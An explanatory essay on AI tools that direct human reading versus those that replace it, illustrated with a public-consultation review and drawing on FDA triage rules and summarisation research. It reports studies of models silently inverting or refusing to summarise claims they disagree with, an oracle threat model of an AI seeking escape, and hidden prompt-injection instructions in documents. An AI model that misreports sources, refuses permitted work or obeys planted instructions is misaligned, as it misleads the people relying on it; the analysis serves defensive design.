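# Designing AI to direct human reading rather than replace it

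## Outputs that direct reading and outputs that replace it

Much professional work consists of going through a pile of documents to reach a decision, and people now use AI tools for much of that process. Lawyers use them to find the relevant emails in a lawsuit, hospitals to sort scans, and civil servants to get through letters from the public. The tools help in two ways. They can produce *triage outputs*, which change what a person reads, in what order, or how closely, for instance by moving a letter up the pile or highlighting a paragraph in it. The name comes from emergency medicine, where staff sort patients by urgency before treating them. The tools can also read the documents themselves and produce a summary, an answer, a verdict or a draft reply, which is a *substitute output* if the person uses it in place of the source.

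Suppose a government department consults the public on proposed rules for home heating and receives 10,000 written responses. In 200 of them, people report a safety problem, such as a boiler that leaks gas or an alarm that failed to sound. The team reviewing the responses does not know how many of these reports there are or where to find them. At three minutes a response, reading everything would take 500 hours. The team has about 100 hours, enough to read 2,000 responses. If it picked those at random, it would find about 40 of the safety reports and miss the other 160.

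### A scale of outputs

An AI tool could help this team in at least seven ways, which differ in how much of the original text a person still reads.

| Output | What the tool does with the responses | What a person still reads |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Moves likely safety reports to the top of the queue | Full responses, in a new order, until time runs out |
| Flagging | Puts a yes/no signal on 500 responses | The flagged responses, and as many others as the team chooses |
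| Previewing | Shows one line for each response | The lines, then whichever responses look worth opening |
| Marking passages | Highlights sentences that seem to describe a fault | Full responses, with some sentences standing out |
| Filtering out | Removes 7,000 responses as irrelevant | Some or all of the 3,000 that remain |
| Summarising | Writes two pages on what the public said | Two pages |
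| Answering | Replies that about 150 people report safety problems | One sentence |

The filtering row is hard to classify. Filtering fits the definition of a triage output because it only affects what people read, but it also replaces some reading. It directs people to the responses it keeps, but for the 7,000 it drops, they rely on the tool's verdict ("nothing about safety here") instead of reading them.

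Outputs meant to direct reading can become filters without anyone intending it. A ranked queue keeps every response, but if a team works down it for 100 hours and stops, the bottom 8,000 go unread. Flags also act as a filter if nobody ever opens the unflagged responses. A team that cannot read everything will leave some responses unread with or without an AI tool, but if it uses one, the tool's errors help determine which responses those are.

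### Indicative and informative abstracts

Librarians faced a version of this problem long before language models. Scientific papers multiplied faster than anyone could read them, and abstracting services wrote two types of short summary. An *indicative* abstract describes what a document is about, so that a reader can decide whether to open it. An *informative* abstract condenses what the document says, and a reader may be able to stop there. *Artemis* (2020), a paper on producing indicative summaries, traces the idea of a summary that replaces its source to Edmundson's 1969 work. Both types appear in the international standard for abstracts, ISO's *Documentation* (1976), which was confirmed as current in December 2020.

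One of the standard's sample abstracts, for an X-ray study of lead under pressure, gives the finding that at room temperature and about 130 kilobars, the metal's crystal structure changes from face-centred cubic to hexagonal close-packed. A physicist who needs that pressure can get it from the abstract. An indicative abstract would mention only an X-ray study of lead's crystal structure at high pressure, and the physicist would have to open the paper to find the result.

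The standard asks for an abstract as informative as the document permits, and notes in a footnote that more indicative ones cost less to prepare. The American counterpart, NISO's *Guidelines for Abstracts* (1997), recommends informative abstracts for experiments and surveys, and indicative ones for essays, books, directories and annual reports, which may have no result to state. *Using the Annotated Bibliography as a Resource for Indicative Summarization* points out that library catalogue cards and annotated bibliography entries are everyday indicative texts. A recent software version is *TL;DR Progress* (2024), a tool for exploring research papers. It shows a short summary of each paper alongside details such as its datasets and evaluation metrics, so that a researcher can quickly judge whether the paper is relevant.

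### One sentence, two uses

Indicative texts are not always triage outputs, and informative texts are not always substitutes, because the reader determines which purpose a text serves. ISO gives two purposes for an abstract in consecutive paragraphs: to help readers decide whether they need the whole document, and to spare people with only a fringe interest from reading it at all. Both purposes apply to the same abstract. NISO warns authors that many people will read only the title and the abstract.

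In *Automatic summarising* (1998), the computer scientist Karen Sparck Jones treated a summary's use and its style as separate variables. The uses she listed include retrieving a source, previewing it, substituting for it and refreshing the memory of it, and the styles include indicative and informative. In her worked example, a library service sends librarians summaries of book reviews to help them choose what to buy. The summaries are indicative in style, noting which aspects of a book the reviewer considered and what attitude the reviewer took. But the librarians may not have ready access to the reviews, so they use the summaries as substitutes.

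Sparck Jones also recommended that research start with indicative summaries, because machines of the time could not match a human abstractor. She wanted them used where summaries were helpful but not vital, and where knowledgeable users could check them against the source. Language models have since removed much of the technical reason for starting so modestly, but her condition that users be able to check the summaries remains more relevant.

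Researchers have also used this distinction in their evaluations. In *Summarization with Graphical Elements* (2022), participants compared two summaries of the same news article. They judged which was more useful for deciding whether the article contained what they were looking for and, separately, which was more useful for getting everything they needed without opening it.

A consultation team might be shown this line: "Tenant says the carbon monoxide alarm failed twice." One official uses it as a preview, opens the response and finds that the tenant was describing a neighbour's flat in 2009. Her colleague uses it as a substitute and copies it into a table of incidents without opening the response, so the table is now wrong. No choice of wording could have settled beforehand how each official would use the line. A designer can, however, control whether clicking the line opens the source,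 and whether the team's procedure lets anyone record an incident without having opened it.

The same ambiguity runs through a system already at work. The British government runs around 500 consultations a year, according to the UK government's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, and has built an AI tool, Consult, that sorts responses into themes. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240, and experts took 22 hours to check the results, by the account in the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*. If those are person-hours, they come to about a second and a half per response, so the check cannot have been a reading of the responses. (Staff did review the submissions of stakeholders in detail by hand.)

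A theme label is a triage output when an official uses it to find and read every response about, say, sewage, and a substitute output when the official counts the labels and reports the count. Both uses seem to occur. DSIT, which built Consult, announced in *Government built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that major consultations would soon go ahead without officials reviewing every response individually, though officials would still review the themes and the sorting through a dashboard. In a smaller call for evidence with 800 responses, the department found the themes faster with the tool but still had to read every response to write its full report, according to a UK government evaluation summary.

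Accuracy is what matters for the counting use, and the headline comparison makes Consult look better than it is. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time, but matching either of two groups is easier than matching one. The F1 score, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, gives a like-for-like comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and they scored 0.74 against each other. This is still a good result for Consult, but its lead is much smaller.

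### The strictest definition in use

US medical device regulations define triage software in a way that leaves far less room for this kind of drift. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote the definition after the company Viz.ai applied in 2017 to market a program called ContaCT. The agency approved a new device category for the program in February 2018 and added it to the regulations through *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020).

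Section 892.2080 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 21* covers software that analyses medical images and notifies chosen clinicians that a time-sensitive one is waiting. The software does not mark or highlight any location in the image, and it "does not remove cases from a reading queue". It runs in parallel with the standard of care, the ordinary way of reading scans, which "remains the default option for all cases". The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for these devices adds that they pass on nothing from the image analysis beyond the triage and the notification, so a clinician gets no measurement or suggested diagnosis.

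Together, the conditions require that if the software were switched off, every scan would still get the same reading and only the timing would change.

Neighbouring sections of the same regulations cover software that gives clinicians more information than triage software does. A "medical image analyzer" (section 892.2070) marks or highlights parts of an image that may show an abnormality, and under the rule it is not for triage. Section 892.2060 covers software that characterises a lesion already found, to help clinicians judge whether it looks like cancer. Section 892.2090 covers software that finds, locates and characterises a fracture or lesion. All three leave the decision to the clinician. The FDA places them in the same tier of regulatory control as triage software, class II, which is the middle of three.

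A manufacturer of triage software must show that it triages effectively, and the example in the rule is a shorter time until the right clinician reviews a prioritised image. For the other three, the manufacturer must show that clinicians perform better with the software than without it. This makes sense because a highlight or a diagnosis can change what a clinician sees in the image, while a notification is meant to change only when the clinician looks.

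Highlighting is also triage in the broader sense of the word, because it affects how closely people read. The FDA's definition is narrower, but the agency listed risks even for software that meets it. The software may fail to prioritise an urgent scan, or a notification about one patient may delay the review of another patient's scan. Clinicians may also start treating the notification as a diagnosis, so that it would replace their reading even though the software's output hadn't changed.

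The consultation team could not meet the FDA's standard however carefully it designed its tool, because the standard is based on a hospital where somebody reads every scan anyway. Without the tool, the team reads 2,000 responses and misses most of the safety reports. For a team like this, it is fairer to compare the tool with the reading the team could actually have done.

### Terms for error and for harm

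*Prevalence* is the share of all items that are relevant. If 200 of 10,000 responses report a safety problem, the prevalence is 2%. Suppose the tool flags 500 responses, and 150 of them do report a safety problem.

*Recall*, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of relevant items that the tool flags, here 150 of 200, or 75%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are relevant, here 150 of 500, or 30%. That precision is high relative to the prevalence, since an official would find a safety report in about one in three flagged responses, compared with one in fifty responses opened at random.

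The other 50 safety reports are in the *unflagged set*, the 9,500 responses that the tool did not select. The share of relevant responses in that set is called its *elusion*, and the team can learn it only by reading some of those responses.

Other terms describe what happens to the people who use the tool. *Automation bias* is the habit of relying on a machine's signal instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the definition researchers usually cite, from Mosier and colleagues, which divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong signal, as when an official logs a flagged response as a safety report although the writer was only asking about a subsidy. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because no signal came, as when the official skims past a gas leak mentioned in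 an unflagged response. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found both kinds among people using prescribing software that gave false alerts or failed to give true ones.

*Automation complacency* is the tendency to monitor a tool less carefully because it is usually right. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people catch the fewest errors when they are also handling several tasks at the end of a shift. After three weeks of good flags, the official who spot-checks unflagged responses spends only a few seconds on each. Complacency overlaps with automation bias. Researchers had mostly studied the two separately before *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) set out to explain both with a single model of attention.

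*Deskilling* is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after doing it with a tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians became worse at detecting tumours on their own within three months of getting AI support.

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an AI as *misaligned* if it tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with people's intentions, values, or norms. A model would be misaligned in this sense if it had learned in training that officials give high ratings to good news, and therefore ranked angry responses low. Unlike ordinary mistakes, its errors would disproportionately push critical responses to the bottom of the ranking.

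### Two claims to test

The case for building tools that direct reading comes down to two claims, and neither is true by definition.

One argument is that triage outputs mislead people less than substitute outputs do, because people who open the source see the author's own words and can notice that the tool was wrong. But this doesn't protect them from errors in what they leave unopened, such as the 50 safety reports in the unflagged set. There, a missing flag has the same effect as a false statement that there is nothing to see.

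The other is that triage outputs deskill people less, because people keep reading. This too could be false or only partly true. An official who reads 500 flagged responses stays practiced at judging safety reports, but gets no practice at the separate skill of finding one among 10,000 responses, because the tool now does all of that.

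## What a faulty or misaligned model can do through each kind of output

A two-page summary of the 10,000 consultation responses could mislead the team in three ways. It could leave out something important, such as the fact that most of the failed alarms came from one manufacturer. It could include a detail that nobody wrote. Or it could reword what people wrote in a way that changes the meaning. *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld, 2024) calls these errors omission, hallucination and misrepresentation, and notes that hallucinated details tend to be plausible, so they rarely make a reader suspicious.

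A model can misrepresent a source without stating anything false. Park, Yang and Vaniushkina (2026), in *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*, had language models rewrite about 2,000 news articles as summaries and as stories, and looked for changes to who did what to whom. In one example, "The army burned the village" becomes "the village burned". The new version doesn't contradict the original, so a claim-by-claim fact-check would pass it, but readers no longer learn who was responsible. Two model judges both flagged this kind of distortion in 0.4% of summaries and 6.4% of stories.

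### Noticing an error and judging it

Guidelines for AI interfaces often recommend giving users an easy way to dismiss or correct outputs they don't like. Glassman and colleagues argue that users first have to notice that the AI made a choice and have enough context to judge whether it was a good one. An omission from a summary is hard to notice because the missing detail appears only in the source, which people may be tempted to read less carefully when they have a summary.

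Glassman ran into this problem when she searched Google for the probability of having fraternal twins at different ages. Google's AI-generated answer covered only women aged 35 and older, and gave their chances as 5.1% to 6.9%, depending on age. Further down, another automated answer gave the same numbers in a slightly different format. Both answers came from the same web page, so their agreement only looked like confirmation.

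When she opened that page, she found that the figures covered only women who had used assisted reproductive technology, where clinics often transfer several embryos at once. Both answers had left out the page's rate for women under 35, which was the highest. Google had copied the numbers correctly, but they didn't describe natural births or rise with age. There was no sign of this on the results page, and she found out only because she was curious enough to click.

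Her search about folate in pregnancy went better. Two extracted answers differed by a factor of ten, so she opened both sources and learned that the higher dose was for women at higher risk of a particular birth defect.

Triage outputs can fail the same test. Another example in the paper is a scatter plot in which software places similar documents close together and shows each one as a dot. Users can't tell from the dots whether the software has put two documents far apart that they would have wanted together. They would have to hover over the dots one at a time and remember what they had read. (The design that Glassman and colleagues believe does pass keeps the whole source text legible and varies only how strongly each word stands out.)

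For the consultation team, a flagged response meets both conditions, because an official who opens it can read the full text. An unflagged response is as hard to notice as a sentence missing from a summary.

### When a model disagrees with the source

Some errors in summaries are close to random, but others lean in a consistent direction. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models report a document less accurately when it conflicts with what they learned in training.

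The researchers built 940 pairs of documents. The documents averaged 264 words, and each presented a claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The two documents in each pair were identical except for the claim. In one pair, the first document concluded that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death, and the second that they should sleep on their stomachs. The researchers asked 22 model versions from eight families to summarise each document in one sentence. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim at full strength, even if the model added a separate note disagreeing with it.

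Every model summarized documents it disagreed with less faithfully than documents it agreed with. When the prompt was a simple request for a summary, the gap in the share of faithful summaries ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, with faithful summaries of 99.0% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of the others. Larger models tended to do worse than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B. On contested political and moral questions, where the models had no firm position, their summaries stayed close to the source.

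Whether the change is visible matters most for a reader. Claude Sonnet usually refused to summarise the documents it objected to, which a reader would notice. Other models wrote the opposite of what the document claimed without saying so, which the researchers call silent inversion. A reader would then be told that a study recommended putting infants on their backs when it recommended the reverse.

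Silent inversion became much more common during the training of Tulu-3 70B, a model whose developers have released versions from several stages. An early version inverted 6.2% of 386 documents that made unsafe health claims, false scientific claims or prejudiced claims about social groups. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, it inverted 46.9%. The rate of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. The researchers suggest this happened because the training penalises repeating a harmful claim much more heavily than misreporting it.

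Many of the claims that the models rejected were false, and some were hateful, but a team analysing a consultation still has to know what people believe, including their mistaken beliefs. If 300 people write that heat pumps cause headaches, the department needs to hear about it whether or not it's true, because it may have to respond to them.

The effect was milder on ordinary writing. When seven models summarised 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, 37% to 46% of the direct summaries were unfaithful, but mostly because they weakened the claim. Only two of the 4,592 responses contained a silent inversion. Letters from the public are probably closer to these posts than to the formal documents in the main experiment, although submissions from companies and research institutes may not be.

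Telling the models to report only what the document states helped most of them but made five of fifteen worse. Retraining worked better. When the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries ranked higher, the gap in their own model fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

It is still unknown whether the same bias affects flagging, because the experiments never had models choose documents for a person to read. In the closest test, models labeled a claim as supported by the document, contradicted by it, or neither. On the same 386 documents, the average gap for the 19 open-weight versions was 33.0 points with labels and 30.6 points with one-sentence answers, so restricting the output to a label did not remove the bias. Flagging for relevance is a different task, since a model could reject a claim and still mark the document as worth reading. But if a tool does leave reports unflagged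 because it judges them implausible, the team will find that harder to notice than misquotation.

### Is a narrow output a safe one?

An argument from AI safety seems to favour flags over summaries, whatever the model's biases. A model can do very little harm if its output carries very little information, and a flag carries about as little as possible.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) develops a version of this argument for *oracles*, AI systems that can affect the world only by answering questions. It makes the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that its goal is to escape human control, and that at least one of its possible answers would trick or persuade people into releasing it. A *low-bandwidth oracle* is safe under these assumptions because it can choose only from a list of answers that its designers believe to be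 harmless. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". For longer answers, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

A single flag fits this description well, but a flagging tool produces 10,000 yes/no answers, and the team acts on all of them together. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that individually safe answers may be dangerous in combination. Suppose messages of up to 5 bits are safe, and the designers want the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. If they ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, each could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend splitting a question only if people can verify each partial answer before moving on to the next.

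It is possible to calculate how much information a set of flags carries. If a tool selects *k* items out of *n*, the amount in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible selections. For 1,500 items out of 10,000:

log₂ C(10,000, 1,500) ≈ 10,000 × H(0.15) ≈ 10,000 × 0.61 = 6,100 bits

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, and H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the average information in one yes/no signal that is positive with probability *p*.

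A 300-word summary has about 1,800 characters, including spaces. English text is so predictable that, by a common estimate, it carries only about one bit of information per character, so the summary carries about 1,800 bits. The selection carries more than three times as much. Even 500 flags, the number in the consultation example, carry about 2,900 bits, and a complete reordering of the 10,000 responses carries about 118,000.

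Flags are therefore not safer because they carry less information. They are safer because the model can't use them to assert a falsehood about a document. It can't tell the team that nobody reported a gas leak, or that a tenant praised her landlord when she had complained about him. All it can do is decide which of the responses the team will see, and members of the public wrote those. A pattern of flags could in principle encode a message, but an official working through the pile wouldn't be able to read it. (Another AI system that received the flags as input might be, so this protection is weaker if people aren't the ones using them.)

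### Misleading people with true documents

A model that can't state a falsehood can still mislead people by choosing what they read. If the tool flagged safety reports about one brand of boiler and ignored those about its competitors, the team would read 150 genuine letters and recommend action against the wrong company.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, uses a mathematical model to show how a filter can reverse the conclusion of a whole literature. Suppose 100 independent papers address a yes/no question and 80 get it right. An AI reviewer only accepts or rejects papers, and makes no statements about their contents. It has the wrong answer, and accepts every paper that agrees with it but only one in five of those that don't. That leaves 20 papers with the wrong answer and 16 with the right one, so anyone who goes by the majority will be wrong. In general, if a share *q* of the papers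 is correct, the majority of accepted papers is wrong whenever the reviewer accepts less than (1 − *q*)/*q* of the papers that disagree with it, which is one in four when *q* is 80%.

#### Experiments on biased rankings

Psychologists have tested how far selection and ordering can move people's opinions, mostly with search engines. In the best-known work, *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Epstein and Robertson reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about the candidates, said whom they would vote for, used a mock search engine and then answered again. Some saw results with pages favourable to one candidate at the top. The researchers concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and that a manipulator could disguise the bias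 so that people showed no awareness of it.

The effect is probably real, but that number overstates it. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that the researchers' measure adds together the shifts towards every candidate. Someone who wanted to rig an election would favour only one. In the first experiment, 34 people saw a ranking that favoured candidate A, and her supporters among them rose from 8 to 22. Another 34 saw a ranking that favoured candidate B, and his supporters rose from 23 to 24. The measure adds the two gains, 14 and 1, and divides the total by the 31 people who already supported the favoured candidates, which gives 48%.

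The most realistic experiment took place in India just before a real election. The measure was 10.6% there, and reached about 20% only after the researchers excluded people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. Zweig calculates that the rankings shifted 2% to 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate. She notes that this is still enough to matter in a close election.

Epstein's later work extends the finding beyond elections, using a similar measure. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, recruited 1,137 people who had no strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of sexual orientation. Biased rankings increased the number of people choosing the favoured view by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. In the AI experiment, the number rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people who saw a biased ranking,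 a net increase equal to about 13% of that group.

Other researchers have found no effect of ranking on attitudes in some settings. In a preregistered study, *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) gave people ten search results on a debated topic, with the two sides equally represented, and varied only the order. Attitudes changed by about the same amount however biased the order was. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view was more common among the results they examined. *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) also reports that the level of bias in the results did not affect how much users' attitudes changed.

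These findings are compatible if rankings influence people mainly by determining what they read. In Epstein's experiments, participants had 30 results and at most 15 minutes, so they could easily stop before reaching the other side's best pages. With only ten results, evenly split, participants were less likely to miss something because of the order. A biased queue should therefore do little harm if a consultation team reads every response, but much more if the team stops after 2,000 of 10,000.

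The evidence that answers are more persuasive than rankings is thin. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* that biased answer boxes above the search results shifted voting preferences by up to 38.6%. A single exchange with a simulated voice assistant shifted them by more than 40%, and several exchanges with the same bias shifted them by more than 65%. The first two figures are no larger than the 48% in Epstein and Robertson's first ranking experiment, although the studies differ too much for a close comparison.

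People act differently after reading an answer than after seeing a ranking. Answer boxes could reduce the number of search results people click, leaving them fewer chances to come across a source that disagrees. People may also adopt an answer's criteria as well as its conclusion. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) found in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* that users picked up a snippet's way of evaluating the question and used it in their own arguments.

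#### Feeds ranked for engagement

A ranking can mislead people without anyone wanting it to. Armstrong and O'Rourke cite news aggregators as very weak manipulative oracles, because they deliver news that reinforces what their users already think. Similarly, a social media feed ranked for engagement orders posts by how likely people are to click, comment or keep scrolling. If angry posts get more clicks, the feed will show more of them, and users may come to think that everyone is angry, even if every post is sincere and accurate.

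The consultation tool could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the department trains it on how long officials spend reading each flagged response. It would learn to favour long, dramatic letters, and a one-line note that an alarm didn't sound would drop down the list. The training signal would differ from what the team wants, which is enough for misalignment in the sense of the previous section, even without any intent to deceive.

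### Errors that leave no trace

When the tool flags a response that has nothing to do with safety, an official finds out within about three minutes. In the running example, 350 of the 500 flags are false alarms, and reading them takes 17.5 hours. That time is wasted, but the team can see the problem and complain about it. Once officials have read all the flagged responses, they also know the tool's precision without running a separate test.

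Readers learn nothing about the model's recall, because the 50 safety reports it missed are among the responses they haven't opened. Someone who reads only a summary also can't see what it left out.

Glassman and colleagues caution that if a second model checks the first, users would then have to check the second model. Recent evidence also shows that model checkers are especially weak at catching omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied AI tools that listen to medical consultations and write the clinical notes. In published audits of these tools, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

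The researchers built 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one containing a single error. They measured how often a model judge with access to the transcript gave the flawed note a lower score. Guessing would get 0.5. Eight judge designs got between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing. Rewording the instructions and combining several votes did not make the judges reliable enough to use.

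Fox and colleagues think this is because the question "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to check. Their results support this explanation, since detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods still caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, while raising false alarms on 6.2%. The weakness also appears outside medicine. They cite AbsenceBench, a test that gives models the original and edited versions of a document side by side. Models caught insertions with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, depending on the type of text, but did far worse on deletions.

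Human reviewers may not share this weakness. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians checking notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as other mistakes. But the consultation team would have to check a summary against 10,000 letters, a much larger job than checking one note against one appointment.

People don't see missing flags in daily use, but they can check for them by opening an unflagged response and asking whether it reports a safety problem. This kind of specific question made detection easier in Fox and colleagues' experiments. The team can also estimate how many reports the tool missed by checking a random sample of unflagged responses. Omissions from a summary are harder to check because a missing sentence doesn't belong to any one response, and reviewers could disagree about whether the summary needed it.

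### Text written to manipulate the tool

Some errors come from the people who write the documents. Once authors know an AI tool will process their text, they have a reason to write for the tool. They can use words they expect it to pick up, send the same message many times, or include instructions that a model may follow and a human reader may never see. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) mentions preprints whose authors hid such instructions to influence AI-assisted peer review.

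Jiang and colleagues argue that summaries are more exposed to manipulative sources than ranked lists are. A manipulative page in a list of search results occupies one slot and leaves the other pages unchanged. A summariser blends its sources into a single text, so one source can distort all of it. In their example, a user asks what to do in Paris today. Three sources report a severe weather alert and advise people to stay indoors, while two promote an outdoor amusement park and contain instructions to highlight the park and suppress other information. The user may then get a recommendation to visit the park.

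The consultation tool would contain the damage in the same way if it scored each response separately. An instruction planted in a response might then get that response flagged, and an official would open it and see what the author had tried to do. If the tool compared many responses at once, an instruction planted in one could affect how it treated the others.

Mass submissions are harder to defend against. If the tool flags only the 500 highest-scoring responses, a campaign that sends 400 copies of an alarming letter could fill most of those places. Officials would soon recognise the copies, but they wouldn't see the genuine reports the copies displaced.

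Jiang and colleagues propose scoring each source by how informatively it agrees with the others, and dropping the low-scoring ones before writing the summary. They report that this makes summaries more accurate and harder to manipulate. The method suits questions that many sources can answer, such as whether there is a storm in Paris. It would work less well for the consultation team, because a tenant reporting a leak in her own kitchen has nobody to corroborate her.

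### Harms by type of output

The table applies these findings to the seven outputs in the consultation example.

| Output | What a faulty or misaligned model could do | How the team would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Push one kind of response below the point where the team stops reading | By reading some responses from the bottom of the queue |
| Flagging | Leave real safety reports unflagged, or waste time on irrelevant responses | False alarms become obvious on reading; missed reports come to light only if someone opens unflagged responses |
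| Previewing | Make an urgent response look trivial, or misstate what it contains | By opening the response, which a dull preview discourages |
| Marking passages | Draw attention away from the sentence that matters | By reading the unmarked text, which is still on the page |
| Filtering out | Remove safety reports, or all the responses from one group | By checking the removed responses, if the team can still get at them |
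| Summarising | Omit, invent or misrepresent what people wrote, or state the opposite | Inventions and reversals come to light when someone checks a statement against the responses; omissions require reading the responses themselves |
| Answering | Give a false number, or a correct one without the context needed to interpret it | By opening the sources, if the answer links to them |

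## Deciding which reading can be replaced

A summary can mislead readers in more ways than a flag can, but the consultation team has time to read only a fifth of the responses, so it has to leave some of the reading to the tool. The team must decide where a human reader is least needed. That depends on why people are reading and how much work it takes to check the tool's output against the source.

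### Purpose and the cost of checking

People read documents at work for at least five purposes.

| Purpose | Example | What it takes to check the tool's output | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an item | Finding reports of gas leaks among 10,000 responses | Opening the items the tool selected, and a sample of the others | Direct the reading |
| Extracting a fact | Looking up a deadline in a long regulation | Reading the clause the tool cites | Replace the reading, with a link to the clause |
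| Judging a case | Diagnosing a patient from a file | Working through most of the file again | Direct the reading |
| Learning a subject | Getting to know how heat pumps work | Knowing the subject already, which a learner doesn't | Direct the reading |
| Answering for a decision | Telling a minister what the public said | Reading the evidence for each claim the decision rests on | Replace the background reading only |

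Three other quantities can change the starting point: how often the model is wrong, how often a person would be wrong after reading the source, and how much damage an uncaught error does. They fit into a rough comparison of expected costs, in hours of work:

- Reading the source: R + hL
- Using the output unchecked: eL
- Using the output and checking it: C + (1 − d)eL

Here R is the time to read the source and C is the time to check the output. The chance of error is h for the human reader and e for the model. The check catches a share d of the model's errors, and L is the loss from an error that nobody catches.

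Suppose an official needs a deadline from a 200-page regulation. Reading it all takes 7 hours, and checking the clause the model cites takes 2 minutes. The model is wrong 5% of the time, and an official who reads the whole regulation is wrong 2% of the time. The check catches 90% of the model's errors, and an uncaught error takes 100 hours to fix. Including the time spent fixing errors, reading the regulation takes 9 hours on average, using the model's answer unchecked takes 5 hours, and using it with the check takes about half an hour.

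The saving nearly disappears if checking is difficult. If the check takes the official 6 hours and catches only half of the errors, the checked answer comes to 8.5 hours, which is hardly better than reading the regulation.

C is also much higher for omissions than for false statements, because finding what the tool left out may mean reading everything.

It's easy to be too optimistic about d, because people don't always carry out the checks a procedure gives them. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami et al., 2026) tested CoSLR, a tool that drafts literature reviews and makes researchers approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of the 63 users rated their trust in its summaries without further human checking at 4 or 5 out of 5. Trust was somewhat higher among people who expected the tool to save them time. The survey measured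 attitudes and didn't record how carefully anyone checked, but designers probably shouldn't count on a careful review at each checkpoint.

### Four tasks

Looking up a deadline is the easiest task to hand over, as the calculation shows. The remaining danger is an answer that is accurate but incomplete, like Google's figures for fraternal twins, which covered only women who had used fertility treatment. A regulation might set a deadline in clause 40 and exempt small landlords in clause 112. The tool should link to the clause it used, and the official should look for exceptions if a mistake would have serious consequences.

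**Learning about heat pumps.** A new official who will work on heating policy for two years needs to know which questions to ask and when a manufacturer's claim sounds wrong, as well as the facts. The expected-cost comparison doesn't capture this, because it counts the time and effort of reading but not what she learns from it. The tool can choose a good first report and suggest what to read next, but she should do the reading herself.

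A doctor can check a statement about a blood test by looking at the result, but checking a diagnosis in a difficult case takes longer because she has to consider which other diseases would explain the same findings. For such a diagnosis, it makes sense for an AI tool to point out findings she may have overlooked, or to offer its diagnosis after she has formed her own view.

Analysing the consultation includes finding the safety reports and counting how many people raised common themes such as cost. The tool can flag possible safety reports, since an official can check each one in three minutes. The team can leave most of the counting to the tool and measure the error on a random sample, because one misfiled letter among thousands hardly changes the total.

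The third job is telling the minister what the public said. Officials have to answer for what they tell her, so their advice should claim only what they have checked. Suppose the tool reports that about 150 people described a safety problem, and links to all of their responses. Reading those responses takes seven and a half hours. If they are all genuine, the team can tell the minister that at least 150 people reported problems. It can't say that *only* about 150 did, because ruling out others would mean reading the remaining 9,850 responses, which would take more than 490 hours.

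### Learning from summaries and from links

The advice to the new official rests largely on seven experiments with 10,462 participants, reported in *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025, PNAS Nexus). People learned about a topic from either AI summaries or web links, then wrote advice about it for someone else. Melumad and Yun expected the summaries to produce shallower knowledge because they spare people the work of finding and combining sources.

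*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first four experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden and researched the subject with either Google or ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT could have done worse because it gave them different information. The second experiment, with 1,979 people, ruled this out. Everyone typed one query and then saw the same results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary.

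The third experiment tested another possible explanation, that people behave differently on Google and on ChatGPT. Both groups used Google to learn about a healthier lifestyle, but one group used ordinary search results and the other used AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates for some searches.

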